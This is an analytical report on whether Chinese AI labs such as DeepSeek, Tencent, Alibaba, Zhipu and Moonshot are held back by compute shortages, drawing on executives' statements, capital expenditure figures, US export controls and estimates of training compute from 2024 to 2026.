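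Tang argued that a comparison of open models leaves out most of the American side, because Chinese labs publish their models for anyone to download and the leading American labs do not. His argument did not involve chips. eWeek adds that, in Tang's view, the hidden American systems have "far greater compute and capital" behind them, but ChinaTalk's translation of the passage contains nothing like this.

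When Tang discussed compute on the panel, he was mostly cheerful or sceptical. He recalled that universities used to have one AI chip or none, while companies had ten thousand. He said that by early 2026 many universities had a good number, and companies might have only ten times as many. He thought this would help academics come up with new ideas.

Tang was sceptical about simply using more compute. He said a lab might expand its training data from 10 terabytes to 30 and then to 100, but it had to ask what it gained and how much compute that took. It could spend one or two billion and get very little back. He called scaling the dumbest way to make progress and proposed judging labs by "intelligence efficiency", the gain in intelligence for each unit of investment. Falling returns of that kind would be an argument against calling compute the binding constraint, but Tang didn't go that far.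 He said that scaling still brought gains and that Zhipu would probably continue with it.

Answering Li's last question, Tang acknowledged a research gap, above all in company labs, and hoped that the government could help to free people like Lin for creative work. Translations differ on whether he said that Lin or compute was tied up. ChinaTalk has him say that Lin is "still tied up with delivery work", and Geopolitechs that "compute is tied up in delivery". ChinaTalk's version fits better, because Tang goes on to talk about giving smart people more time to innovate.

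Li, the moderator, made the panel's plainest appeal for more compute, closing with a call for more capital and more chips for young researchers.

### Moonshot's leaders on efficiency

No Moonshot leader appears to have named chips as the company's main limit in any published remark from 2024 to 2026. Yang Zhilin's talk at AGI-Next, which ChinaTalk summarises, was about "token efficiency", meaning how much a model learns from each word fragment of its training data. His team had doubled it by using Muon, an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training). The team then had to fix an instability in training before it could train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model.

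Such a gain saves chips because the computation in a training run grows in proportion to the number of word fragments the model processes. A model that learns as much from half the data needs about half the computation. Yang also described a new design, Kimi Linear, that runs six to ten times as fast. A standard Transformer compares each word fragment with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples that part of the work, but only doubles it in a linear design.

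But a lab that is running out of good training text would want better token efficiency even if it had unlimited chips. Yang had already discussed data in a February 2024 interview. ChinaTalk's introduction to its translation, *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*, lists "data challenges" among the main points and does not list chips. At AGI-Next, Yang presented efficiency as a route to stronger agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. His talk is therefore not evidence of a chip shortage, though it is consistent with one.

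Zhang Yutong, Moonshot's president, said at the World Economic Forum, "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute," and that this had forced the company to focus on fundamental research and efficiency. Fortune (2026) quotes her just after a passage on US export controls, but the quotation doesn't mention them. A young company might be unable to scale up compute because no one will sell it chips or because it can't afford enough of them, and she did not say which. The forum was also an awkward place to complain, because she was on a panel with Dawson Tong, who runs Tencent's cloud business, and the speakers broadly agreed that China was not treating AI as a race for compute, according to Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*.

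In late March 2026 Yang shared a stage with Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, and two other company leaders at the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing. Trivium China's *China’s AI leaders warn of compute crunch* (2026) takes its title from that panel. The title refers only to the leaders as a group, and reporters had taken liberties in covering AGI-Next, so it is not enough evidence to attribute a particular claim to Yang or Zhang Peng. In an interview at the same forum, reported in China Daily's *Moonshot AI founder talks about future plans as Musk praises work*, Yang talked about redesigning the core architecture of large models.

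Moonshot's staff may speak more openly in private. A writer who met a group of its researchers in Beijing, during a ten-day tour of Chinese AI companies, came home convinced that compute shortages were holding Chinese AI back, and said so in the headline of Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*. Semafor, citing The Information, reports that Moonshot has also been looking for more advanced Nvidia chips for its next model. Moonshot's lack of public complaint is therefore poor evidence that it has enough chips.

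## What do Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu tell investors about chip supply?

Tencent, Alibaba and Zhipu are all listed, so they run a legal risk if they mislead investors, whereas a speaker who gets something wrong at a conference risks little. The legal risk is greatest for statements of fact, such as what a company spent last quarter. It is lower for forecasts, because an honest forecast can turn out to be wrong.

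The most useful figure is capital expenditure, a company's spending on long-lived assets such as chips and data centres. A company that wants chips and can afford them but can't get them will spend less than it planned.

| Company and period | Plan | Actual capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent, 2024 | | $10.7 billion, about 77 billion yuan |
| Tencent, 2025 | A "low teens" percentage of revenue; lowered in November | About 78 billion yuan (estimate), some 10 per cent of revenue |
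| Tencent, 2026 | Substantially more than in 2025, above all in the second half | 166.2 billion yuan in nine months |
| Alibaba, three years from early 2025 | More than 380 billion yuan, or about 32 billion a quarter; later raised | 31.5 billion yuan in July to September 2025; 118.2 billion in April to September 2026 |

### Tencent's unspent budget in 2025

Tencent's capital expenditure tripled in 2024, to 12 per cent of revenue. In March 2025 its president, Martin Lau, said this spending would rise to the "low teens" as a percentage of revenue, according to RTÉ's *Tencent to boost AI spending in 2025 after beating Q4 estimates* (2025).

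Instead, spending fell each quarter, from about 27 billion yuan in the first to 19.1 billion in the second (Dolphin Research, *Tencent (Minutes)*, 2025) and 13 billion in the third. Spending 13 per cent of revenue in the third quarter would have meant about 25 billion.

On the November call, Tencent's executives said that spending for 2025 would miss their earlier forecast range but still exceed that of 2024, according to Wallstreetcn's *Tencent conference call* (2025). Yicai Global's *Tencent's Third-Quarter Profit Jumps 19% on Gaming, Advertising, and AI Gains* reports that they attributed the cut to a change in the supply of AI chips and denied any change of strategy. Dataconomy's *Tencent slows spending due to lack of GPUs* (2025) reports that they predicted a further fall, but that can't be right if the year was to beat 2024, since the last quarter then had to reach at least 17 billion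 yuan. It probably did, because Tencent later reported that its operating capital expenditure, which is nearly all of the total, rose 84 per cent from that quarter to the next, and this puts the last quarter of 2025 at about 17 billion.

Tencent had the money to buy more chips. Dolphin Research put its third-quarter free cash flow, the cash left over after investment, at 58.5 billion yuan, more than four times what it invested. Tencent's 2025 accounts are therefore good evidence that it wanted more chips than it could buy. They don't show whether American or Chinese rules were responsible, because in those months Washington was slow to license the H20 and Beijing was pressing companies not to buy Nvidia's chips.

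### Enough chips for whom?

On the same November call, Lau said that Tencent had enough GPUs (the type of chip Nvidia makes) for its own use. Sun reports in TMTPost that he was answering a question about whether Tencent was investing too timidly in AI and might lose ground to competitors. But he also said that the shortage was slowing Tencent's cloud business, which rents computing power to other companies. When chips are scarce, he explained, "we actually prioritize internal use as opposed to renting it out externally" (DealStreetAsia, *China's Tencent says chip shortage curbs cloud growth despite strong Q3 results*).

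Both statements can be true, because a chip shortage can limit a company's cloud business without limiting its model team. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, needs 80,000 for its own models and products, and has customers who want to rent 50,000. If it serves itself first, it has 20,000 left to rent out and turns away demand for another 30,000. An extra 30,000 chips would all go to customers, which would raise cloud revenue but not improve the company's models.

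So in late 2025 Tencent was telling investors something quite different from what Liang had said about DeepSeek. Two months later, at AGI-Next, Yao treated compute as a possible future bottleneck, which fits with Lau's answer.

But how many chips are "enough" depends on what a company is trying to do. Tencent was rebuilding its Hunyuan models at the time, and management said in May 2026 that it had started with a smaller model to test every stage of the new system before building larger ones. A team working on a small model needs fewer chips. The question also gave Lau a reason to sound reassuring.

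By May 2026, Tencent's management was describing a worse chip shortage. According to the condensed transcript in Dolphin Research's *Tencent (Trans)* (2026), the company had to supply its Hunyuan models, agents in WeChat, its chatbot Yuanbao, two work assistants, advertising and games from the same stock of chips. It had put these ahead of its cloud business, knowingly delaying cloud revenue. Management said GPU shortages were worse in China than elsewhere because of "policy limits and constrained domestic capacity". Ordinary processors and networking equipment were not a problem.

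### What happened when Chinese-designed chips arrived

On the same call, Tencent said its capital expenditure would rise substantially in 2026, especially in the second half, as more Chinese-designed ASICs arrived each month. An ASIC is a chip built for a narrow range of tasks, here running AI models. It said some of the new chips would go to its cloud business.

The forecast was right about spending. Wei (2026), in *腾讯三季度资本开支升至814亿元，大额算力预付款拖累自由现金流*, reports that Tencent's capital spending was 31.9 billion yuan in the first quarter, 52.8 billion in the second and 81.4 billion in the third. The third-quarter figure was more than six times that of a year earlier and equal to 39 per cent of revenue. *腾讯第三季度资本开支同比增长超500% 国产算力链迎战略机遇期* (Eastmoney, 2026) reports that forecasters had expected about 55 billion.

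This timing supports Tencent's explanation for 2025, since the company spent heavily once chips were available. But the figures don't show how many of the chips were Chinese, because the total also covers imported equipment, data centres, land and offices. The sixfold rise in spending also bought less than six times the compute. Lau said in November that equipment prices had been high all year and would stay high in 2027.

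Capital expenditure also leaves out a large part of what Tencent paid for compute, because the company reports prepayments for computing power under operating cash flow. Tencent reported free cash flow of minus 69.1 billion yuan for the third quarter, and said it would have been plus 16.9 billion without these prepayments. The difference is 86 billion yuan, more than the quarter's capital expenditure. The prepayments helped turn net cash of 58.2 billion yuan at the end of June into net debt of 13.7 billion three months later.

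Tencent's management said on the August call that the company could make more than 30 per cent by reselling computing power it had paid for a few months earlier, but would not do so, according to the commentator Weixi Zhibei (2026), in *小微日活3000万*. It expected to earn more from its own AI products than from renting out the chips, as ServerNews' *Tencent мгновенно озолотится, сдав в аренду свои GPU* (2026) also reports. If the 30 per cent figure is accurate, the market price of compute had risen steeply within months.

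### The shortage moves from the cloud to training

On 16 November 2026, two days before Tencent's next call, the United States restricted much of the computing power rental that its 2023 rule had allowed. Data centres outside China now need a licence to supply a Chinese company with computing power above 12 million on the US index of processing performance. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s.

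The first question on the call was about this rule. Lau called it regrettable and said it set everyone in China back. Lau also said that training would suffer and that the next version of Tencent's model might take longer to release. Weixi Zhibei notes that Tencent had released a major version about every two months since rebuilding its systems in February, so investors expected the next one around the turn of the year. Yicai Global's *Tencent's Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026) adds that, in Lau's view, companies lose advanced compute whether they rent it abroad or build their own data centres there.

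James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, said, however, that Chinese chips could already run inference efficiently for models such as Hy4 Flash, and that it took surprisingly few of them. The number of tokens each chip could process had risen far more in twelve months than Tencent had expected. Tencent was also giving more capacity to outside customers. Its revenue from renting out GPUs grew by more than 30 per cent in one quarter, and its year-on-year cloud revenue growth rose from 21 to 35 per cent.

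Tencent's position reversed within a year. In November 2025 it had enough chips for its own models but too few for cloud customers. In November 2026 it had more chips for customers, but its next model was likely to be late.

Training a large model takes thousands of powerful chips that work on the same problem for weeks and constantly exchange results. To serve users, a company can divide requests among many small groups of weaker chips. More Chinese chips can therefore end a shortage of inference compute without helping much with training, so a company's total chip count doesn't show whether it has enough compute for both.

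Lau is also more specific than most people who complain about chips, because he names a product that he says a particular rule will probably delay. But he made this forecast two days after the rule came out, and the model could also be late for other reasons. Tencent has at least acted on the forecast. Mitchell said the company was withdrawing from some prepaid computing contracts because of the recent changes and might get some of the money back.

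Lau expected the setback to be temporary. According to Caixin's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026), his view is that the US embargo slows AI down until the domestic supply chain catches up. Tencent plans to keep capital spending near its 2026 peak through 2027.

### Alibaba: demand ahead of servers

Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would invest more in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years than it had in the previous ten, according to MarketBeat (2025). Morningstar's *Alibaba* reports that the company put the sum at more than 380 billion yuan and later said it would spend more than that because demand was exceeding its expectations.

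Alibaba's management told investors, probably on the November 2025 call, that "we're not even able to keep pace with the growth in customer demand" in deploying new servers, according to Briefly's *Alibaba can't deploy AI servers fast enough to meet demand*. The quotation doesn't mention chips, and a company can be slow to install servers because it is waiting for buildings, power or memory. In the quarter before that call, Alibaba spent 31.5 billion yuan, almost exactly the quarterly average its plan implied. In the same quarter, Tencent spent about half of what its own plan implied, so Alibaba's accounts are weaker evidence of a chip shortage in 2025 than Tencent's.

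Alibaba also rationed its capacity differently from Tencent, which had put its own models ahead of customers. According to Briefly, Alibaba gave customers who used its full range of cloud services priority over those who only rented a GPU for simple inference. Its model staff complained in March 2026 that outsiders could get its computing power more easily than they could. Both companies described the same kind of scarcity, but Tencent's cloud business went short, while at Alibaba it was the Qwen team, which agrees with what Lin had said about deliveries.

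In May 2026 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told investors that the company would probably spend "far, far" more than its earlier target, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba, Tencent Investors Look Past Slow Growth to AI Potential* (2026). Alibaba had just reported its first operating loss since 2021, partly because of AI spending. Its capital expenditure then rose from $3.9 billion in the March quarter to $10 billion in the June quarter. The Stack's *Alibaba's profit takes a hit as data centre bill spikes* reports that Wu expected such investments to pay for themselves within about three years.

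Alibaba's capital expenditure fell back to 50.5 billion yuan, about $7.5 billion, in the September quarter. Alibaba mentions swings in its purchasing cycle, so the drop alone isn't a sign of shortage. Spending was still 60 per cent higher than a year earlier, which the company attributes partly to higher prices for chip components as well as more computing capacity, according to Eastmoney's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026).

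### Alibaba's change of plan in November 2026

Three days after the US rule on overseas data centres, Wu said that Alibaba might lower its long-term target for computing capacity and its overall investment plan. Six months earlier, he had been promising to spend much more than planned. He attributed the possible cut to changes in computing policy around the world, which affected the company's data-centre plans in China and abroad. Rao (2026) reports the remark in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*, written for a news service owned by Tencent.

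The statement is consistent with limited chip supply, since a company that can't get chips has good reason to cut its budget. But Alibaba also had negative free cash flow of about 34 billion yuan in the quarter, and a smaller budget would ease the strain on its finances. Outsiders probably can't separate these two motives.

Wu also set a target of 30 to 45 per cent growth in cloud revenue for the next year, down from the 53 per cent Alibaba had just recorded. According to Rao, the target took account of the new export rules and uncertainty in the supply chain.

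Wu was more confident about Alibaba's own chips, from its subsidiary T-Head. According to Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026), he said that domestic computing power was developing faster than Alibaba had expected and that the company was already using its own chips to train the next Qwen model. He said these chips should fully support the largest training runs by the first quarter of 2027, and that after 2027 T-Head would probably supply the vast majority of Alibaba's new AI chips.

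If Wu is right, Alibaba will have a way around the training problem that Lau described the day before. Wu's claim that training has begun is easier to check than his promise about the largest runs, which depends on a chip that T-Head had announced but not yet released. He didn't say how much of the training used Chinese chips, or how they compared with Nvidia's.

He also said that T-Head's best chips would go first to Alibaba's own models and a few close partners. This would reverse the order of priority that Qwen staff had complained about in March.

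Reports of the call differ on when spending will peak. According to Yicai Global, Wu said Alibaba is moving past its period of heaviest investment. According to Rao, he said that period will be 2027 and the first half of 2028. Rao's version is more likely to be right, because it gives dates and fits Wu's expectation that cash flow will not turn positive until the second half of 2028.

### Zhipu's narrower choice of chips

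Unlike Tencent and Alibaba, Zhipu is on the US Entity List, a register of organisations that need a licence to receive US technology. The Biggish's *Zhipu AI IPO prospectus flags compliance burden from six Chinese AI regulations* reports that the United States added Zhipu in January 2025, alleging military ties. MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* links the listing to the company's closeness to the Chinese government.

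The listing applies to Zhipu as a buyer, regardless of how powerful the chip is. Until April 2025 other Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's H20 without a licence but Zhipu could not, so it already had narrower legal access to Nvidia's products than its larger competitors.

Zhipu has presented its work with Chinese chips as a strength. According to a description of the business published on Webull when the company went public, Zhipu had adapted its model to more than 40 types of Chinese chips. That shows it had many possible suppliers, but not how many chips it had or whether it could train on them.

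Zhipu is also much poorer. It sold its shares at HK$116.20 each, which valued the company at $6.7 billion, according to Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025). The sale raised about HK$4.35 billion, and the prospectus assigned about 70 per cent of that to research and development of Zhipu's large models, as Particle News' *Zhipu's Hong Kong debut raises HK$4.35 billion* reports. That share covers all model research, so it isn't a chip budget. Even if Zhipu had spent the full HK$4.35 billion on chips, it would have matched only four or five days of Tencent's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026.

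A company of Zhipu's size could rent computing power instead of buying it, and Tencent and Alibaba have both invested in Zhipu. But Tencent's cloud business was short of chips until well into 2026 because Tencent met its own needs first. So when a large company tells investors that it has enough chips for internal use, the start-ups that rent from it may still be short.

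## How did the statements change between 2024 and 2026?

In July 2024 Liang named the bans on chip shipments as DeepSeek's problem. In November 2026 Lau told investors that a particular US rule would probably delay Tencent's next model. The complaints became more detailed between those dates, but the speakers and their audiences also changed. The table lists the main statements in order. A blank cell means the reported remark did not cover that point.

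| Date | Speaker | Audience | What is scarce | Cause named | Number given | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Liang, DeepSeek | Readers of Waves | Advanced chips | Bans on shipments | Four times the compute for the same result | More efficient model designs |
| November 2025 | Lau, Tencent | Investors | GPUs for cloud customers | Change in chip supply | | Own needs first |
| November 2025 (probably) | Alibaba management | Investors | Servers in operation | Fast-growing demand | | Priority for customers who use the full range of services |
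| December 2025 | DeepSeek researchers | Readers of the V3.2 report | Training compute | | | More training compute |
| 10 January 2026 | Lin, Qwen | AGI-Next | Compute for research | Deliveries to customers | US compute 10 to 100 times as large | Joint design of models and chips |
| 10 January 2026 | Yao, Tencent | AGI-Next | Researchers who take risks | Culture and a late start | | More work on unproven ideas |
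| 10 January 2026 | Tang, Zhipu | AGI-Next | Time for research | Delivery work | One or two billion spent for little gain | More intelligence per unit of investment |
| 10 January 2026 | Yang, Moonshot | AGI-Next | | | Twice the learning from the same data | Better training methods |
| January 2026 | Zhang Yutong, Moonshot | Davos | Compute | | | Research and efficiency |
| 4 March 2026 | Zhou, Alibaba Cloud | Alibaba staff | Compute for Qwen | "Historical factors" | | |
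| May 2026 | Tencent management | Investors | GPUs | Policy limits and low domestic capacity | | Chinese-designed chips |
| 20 May 2026 | Liang, DeepSeek | Prospective investors (leaked) | Compute | No chips for sale; less capital than in the US | 20,000 chips; a twentieth of US compute | Buying every affordable chip; efficiency |
| September 2026 | Liang, DeepSeek | Investors (unnamed sources) | | | First deliveries in the fourth quarter | Training on Chinese chips |
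| 18 November 2026 | Lau, Tencent | Investors | Advanced compute for training | US restrictions | | Chinese supply chain |
| 19 November 2026 | Wu, Alibaba | Investors | Computing capacity | Policy changes worldwide | Largest training runs on own chips by early 2027 | Alibaba's own chips |
| 1 December 2026 | DeepSeek | Developers | | | 118 yuan of revenue per chip per hour | Inference on Huawei chips |

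### Which speakers can be compared over time?

The table includes Moonshot and Zhipu only in January 2026, so it can't show whether their leaders changed their minds. Alibaba appears several times, but Lin was running a research team and Wu runs the whole group, so a difference between their statements may come from their jobs. Tencent is the best company for comparison because Lau answered investors' questions on the same kind of call in November 2025 and November 2026.

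Changes in Liang's views are harder to trace. By January 2025 he had given two interviews to Waves and otherwise stayed mostly out of the public eye, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters profile. The table has nothing from him between July 2024 and May 2026, a period that includes the American restriction on the H20 and DeepSeek's sudden fame. The May 2026 entry comes from the leaked meeting, which he thought was private, so he may have held many of the same views in 2024 without mentioning them in a published interview.

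The leak also affects how to read later statements. Fan and Li (2026) reported for Bloomberg, in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, that a funding pause followed the leak. After that, Liang had good reason to expect that anything he told investors would end up in the press.

### More numbers, mostly from one leak

Liang gave no figure when he complained about the embargo in 2024. In May 2026 he counted DeepSeek's chips and estimated how many more it would need to train a model as large as the American ones.

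But he had given figures before. He listed High-Flyer's chip purchases in 2023, and the fourfold estimate comes from the same 2024 interview as the complaint. The new figures were meant to stay confidential, and in public, lab leaders still gave few numbers. Lin gave only a very wide range. Yao and Zhang Yutong gave no estimate of the shortage, and neither did Lau when he warned of a delay in November 2026. So most of the apparent move towards giving numbers comes from the leak.

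Public statements became more specific about how limited compute hurt the labs. DeepSeek's researchers linked one weakness of V3.2 to a lack of training compute, and Lau linked a model's delay to the US restrictions. When Liang complained about the bans in 2024, he named no such consequence.

### Money joins chips

In 2024 Liang said money was not DeepSeek's problem. In May 2026 he said compute was short because chips were not for sale in China and because Chinese labs invested less capital than American ones. He called the problem basically unsolvable for now, because Huawei's output was limited too, according to *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文*.

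He also mentioned a cause unrelated to export controls. According to Momentum Works' translation, he said China has too many companies building large general-purpose models, so each gets a small share of the resources, while the United States concentrates its resources in about three companies. He expected the number of serious Chinese competitors to fall to three or four.

DeepSeek was not short of money in 2026. Liang told the same investors that he would be delighted to turn all their money into chips within six months, even at a premium, but couldn't find enough to buy. He said DeepSeek's purchasing department would have done extremely well if it could spend 20 billion yuan that year. The funding round had raised more than 50 billion yuan. Liang had put in around 20 billion of that himself, according to the South China Morning Post's *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng’s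 grip*, so by his own estimate of chip spending, he could have paid for the year's chips without outside investors.

Capital becomes a limit at the scale of the largest American models. Liang said the whole funding round could not pay for a model that size. In 2024 he was not raising money, and DeepSeek was working on much smaller models. He probably added capital to his explanation because he was now comparing DeepSeek with a far more expensive goal and speaking to potential investors.

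Liang's remarks on talent changed more clearly. In 2024 he said that the top 50 experts might not be in China. In 2026 he said, "Talent is not the bottleneck; resources are the biggest bottleneck." No other statement in the table ranks anything above talent so plainly. But "resources" includes money as well as chips, so the statement doesn't rank chips above both talent and money. Liang also conceded that every company was short of AI talent for the moment, though he expected training to fix that within two or three years, and he called keeping his team together DeepSeek's biggest challenge. Yao had ranked people and culture above hardware four months earlier, so the change in Liang's remarks can't be generalised to other labs.

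### Four times the compute or a twentieth?

Liang's estimates of efficiency seem to have reversed. In 2024 he estimated that Chinese labs needed four times the compute of the best foreign labs, but in 2026 his estimate was a twentieth of the American compute. If both figures measured the same thing, Chinese labs would have become 80 times as efficient relative to American ones in under two years.

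They don't, because the later figure allows for a delay of one to two years. Suppose a leading lab trains a model with 100 units of compute, and better methods would let it repeat the result two years later with 10. A Chinese lab that is still only a quarter as efficient would then need 40 units. It could truthfully say that it had matched the model with less than half the original compute, although it had not closed the efficiency gap at all. (These numbers are invented.)

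In May 2026, an investor asked Liang where China might beat the United States besides efficiency, and he named cost and product experience. He said American labs don't develop the skill of economising because they don't have to. He was talking mainly about offering a service cheaply, which is a different skill from training a better model with the same chips. But he saw a link between the two, since a cheaper design lets DeepSeek afford a larger model.

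In 2024, Liang described inefficiency as a handicap. By January 2026, several leaders, including Lin and Zhang Yutong, were presenting thrift as a strength. But none of the later statements includes an update to the fourfold estimate, so they are poor evidence that Chinese labs have caught up in training efficiency. Only a month before AGI-Next, DeepSeek's researchers wrote that they needed more training compute.

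### Did the burden move from training to users?

The evidence is mixed on whether serving users had become the main burden. Tencent's shortage for cloud customers in November 2025 and Lin's remark about deliveries two months later suggest that it had. But DeepSeek's researchers complained about training compute between those two statements, and Liang complained mostly about research and training in May 2026.

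Tencent's statements then moved in the opposite direction. When Lau warned about training in November 2026, Mitchell said he had not yet seen the chip restrictions hurt the cloud business, according to Yicai's *腾讯：资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值* (2026).

The kind of shortage a company faces depends more on its business than on the year. Alibaba and Tencent must supply cloud customers. Liang, however, described DeepSeek's sales as a by-product of its research, and he felt the shortage most when planning a larger model.

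The arrival of Chinese chips explains only some of the change at Tencent, because Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training in June 2026, according to *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026).

### From Nvidia to Chinese chips

The best-supported change is in where the leaders expect to get their chips. In May 2026 Liang expected DeepSeek's next deliveries to be almost entirely Nvidia machines. He said he couldn't count on Huawei's chips to train a much larger model that year, although there might be a chance in 2027 or 2028.

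By September he was telling investors that using more domestic chips for training was a major priority, according to The Information, which cites two people. The delivery date he gave, as early as the fourth quarter, matched his statement in May that Huawei's Ascend 950 systems would ship in the third or fourth quarter. But he had played down these chips in May, and he now gave them a much larger role.

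Two later reports are consistent with this. The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei's AI Chips*, from October, cites two people who said DeepSeek was working closely with Huawei on designing future chips. In November, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) reported that DeepSeek planned to use the Ascend 950 as the core hardware for training its next-generation model. A start in 2027 would fit the timetable Liang gave in May, so he may be carrying out an existing plan.

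DeepSeek's own announcement of 1 December is firmer evidence, but it covers only inference. The company released a version of DeepInfer, the software that runs its models for users, that supports Huawei's chips. It said its live service had shown that these chips could deliver inference to the highest standards, according to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash model already serves many users on Huawei's chips. The software also supports recent Nvidia chips. The release therefore gives no reason to think that DeepSeek can train its next model on Huawei hardware, or that it has given up on Nvidia's.

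Not every lab is waiting for Huawei's chips. Wu is relying on chips from Alibaba's own subsidiary, and Tencent speaks more broadly of Chinese-designed chips. Yicai reports that Lau expects all Chinese AI companies to eventually depend on domestic chips. Audience interest may have encouraged some of these statements. According to ChinaTalk, training on Chinese chips drew more questions than any other topic at Liang's May meeting.

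The leaders are also more confident about the chips than outside analysts. Liang described the hardware gap as his four-to-one ratio of chips plus a two-year delay between Nvidia's systems and Huawei's. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, and Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026. The estimates of the delay differ partly because Liang was comparing whole systems and Epoch AI compares single chips. Huawei can make up for weaker chips by linking more of them together, but each system then uses more of its small output.

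## Do outside evidence and the labs' own conduct show a shortage?

If compute is the labs' main limit, their conduct should show it. A lab short of chips would ration access to its models or charge more for them, release them late, and keep them small. It would also pay above list price for chips and rent capacity abroad. Each of these signs could also have other causes.

| Sign | What else could cause it |
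|---|---|
| Rationed access or high prices | A sudden success, or a wish for profit |
| Late releases | Failed experiments or software trouble |
| Small models | Efficient design, or a lack of money |
| Payment above list price | A worldwide shortage of chips |
| Renting abroad | Users in other countries |

### How much compute can Chinese companies use?

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from 5 to 14 per cent, mainly because they count different things. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, and their share had been falling. That count covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips but excludes smuggled ones. In October 2026 Epoch AI used customs records and domestic production figures to estimate where chips had ended up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 10 per cent of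 the compute since 2022 went to China, including chips China made itself, and 72 per cent to the United States.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the highest figure, 2.8 million H100-equivalents (90 per cent range 1.8 to 4.8 million) out of about 20 million worldwide. The estimate is from early 2026 and includes chips Chinese companies rent in other countries.

| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
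|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

The figures for legal imports and Chinese-made chips rest largely on company reports. For smuggling and rental, ChinaTalk ran simulations that draw each uncertain input at random many thousands of times, so the results are only as reliable as the guesses behind those inputs. ChinaTalk's companion article of the same title instead estimated the compute that Chinese labs need to train and serve their models, and also arrived at 2.8 million. Its author admits to even more guesswork, so the match may be partly luck.

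Even the top of ChinaTalk's range is less than a quarter of the world total, which is growing fast. Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPU chips, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is about 70 per cent of the total compute ChinaTalk estimated Chinese companies could use a few months earlier.

A small national share doesn't prove that any particular lab is short of chips, and figures for single companies are hard to interpret. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Zhipu and MiniMax, another Chinese start-up, put together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). But both Chinese companies rent most of the compute they use for research, and both are far poorer than Anthropic. They might have spent just as little even if they had been free to buy any chip.

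### Did DeepSeek have 50,000 chips or 20,000?

Liang's May 2026 figure of 20,000 "H-equivalents" is far below an early guess by Dylan Patel of the chip-analysis firm SemiAnalysis. According to ChinaTalk, Patel guessed that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips (H100s, H800s and H20s). Most of Liang's chips had only just arrived, so DeepSeek would have had fewer than 10,000 at the start of the year.

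Most of the difference could come from the units, since Patel counted chips and Liang counted H100-equivalents. An H20 has about 15 per cent of the processing power of an H100, so 50,000 H20s would come to only 7,500 H100-equivalents. A hypothetical mix of 10,000 H800s and 40,000 H20s would come to 16,000. But newer chips are more powerful than an H100. ChinaTalk rates a B200 at about 2.5 H100s, so Liang's 20,000 could be as few as 8,000 B200s.

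Liang may also have left out rented chips. Neither man published a list, so the 50,000 is now mostly of historical interest.

DeepSeek is small by either figure. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Colossus 2 would therefore have more than fifty times what Liang said DeepSeek had.

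### How large are the training runs?

Analysts usually estimate training compute by multiplying a model's active parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data, then by six, because each parameter requires about six arithmetic operations per token. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, according to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*. That gives about 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations. The formula leaves out some of the computation, so the estimate is accurate only to an order of magnitude.

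| Model | Released | Active parameters | Estimated training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 2024 | Not published | 4 × 10²⁵ (a guess) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 37 billion | 0.4 × 10²⁵ |
| xAI Grok-3 | February 2025 | Not published | More than 10 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | 0.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Meituan LongCat 2.0 | June 2026 | About 48 billion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
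| Moonshot Kimi K3 | By summer 2026 | 104 billion | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |

The figures for LongCat and Kimi K3 come from Cunningham (2026), *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. Moonshot hasn't said how much data it used for Kimi K3, so Cunningham assumed the same 35 trillion tokens as LongCat. (With that number the bare formula gives 2.2 rather than 2.4, a small difference compared with the uncertainty about the data.) The figures for o1, R1 and Grok-3 come from Epoch AI.

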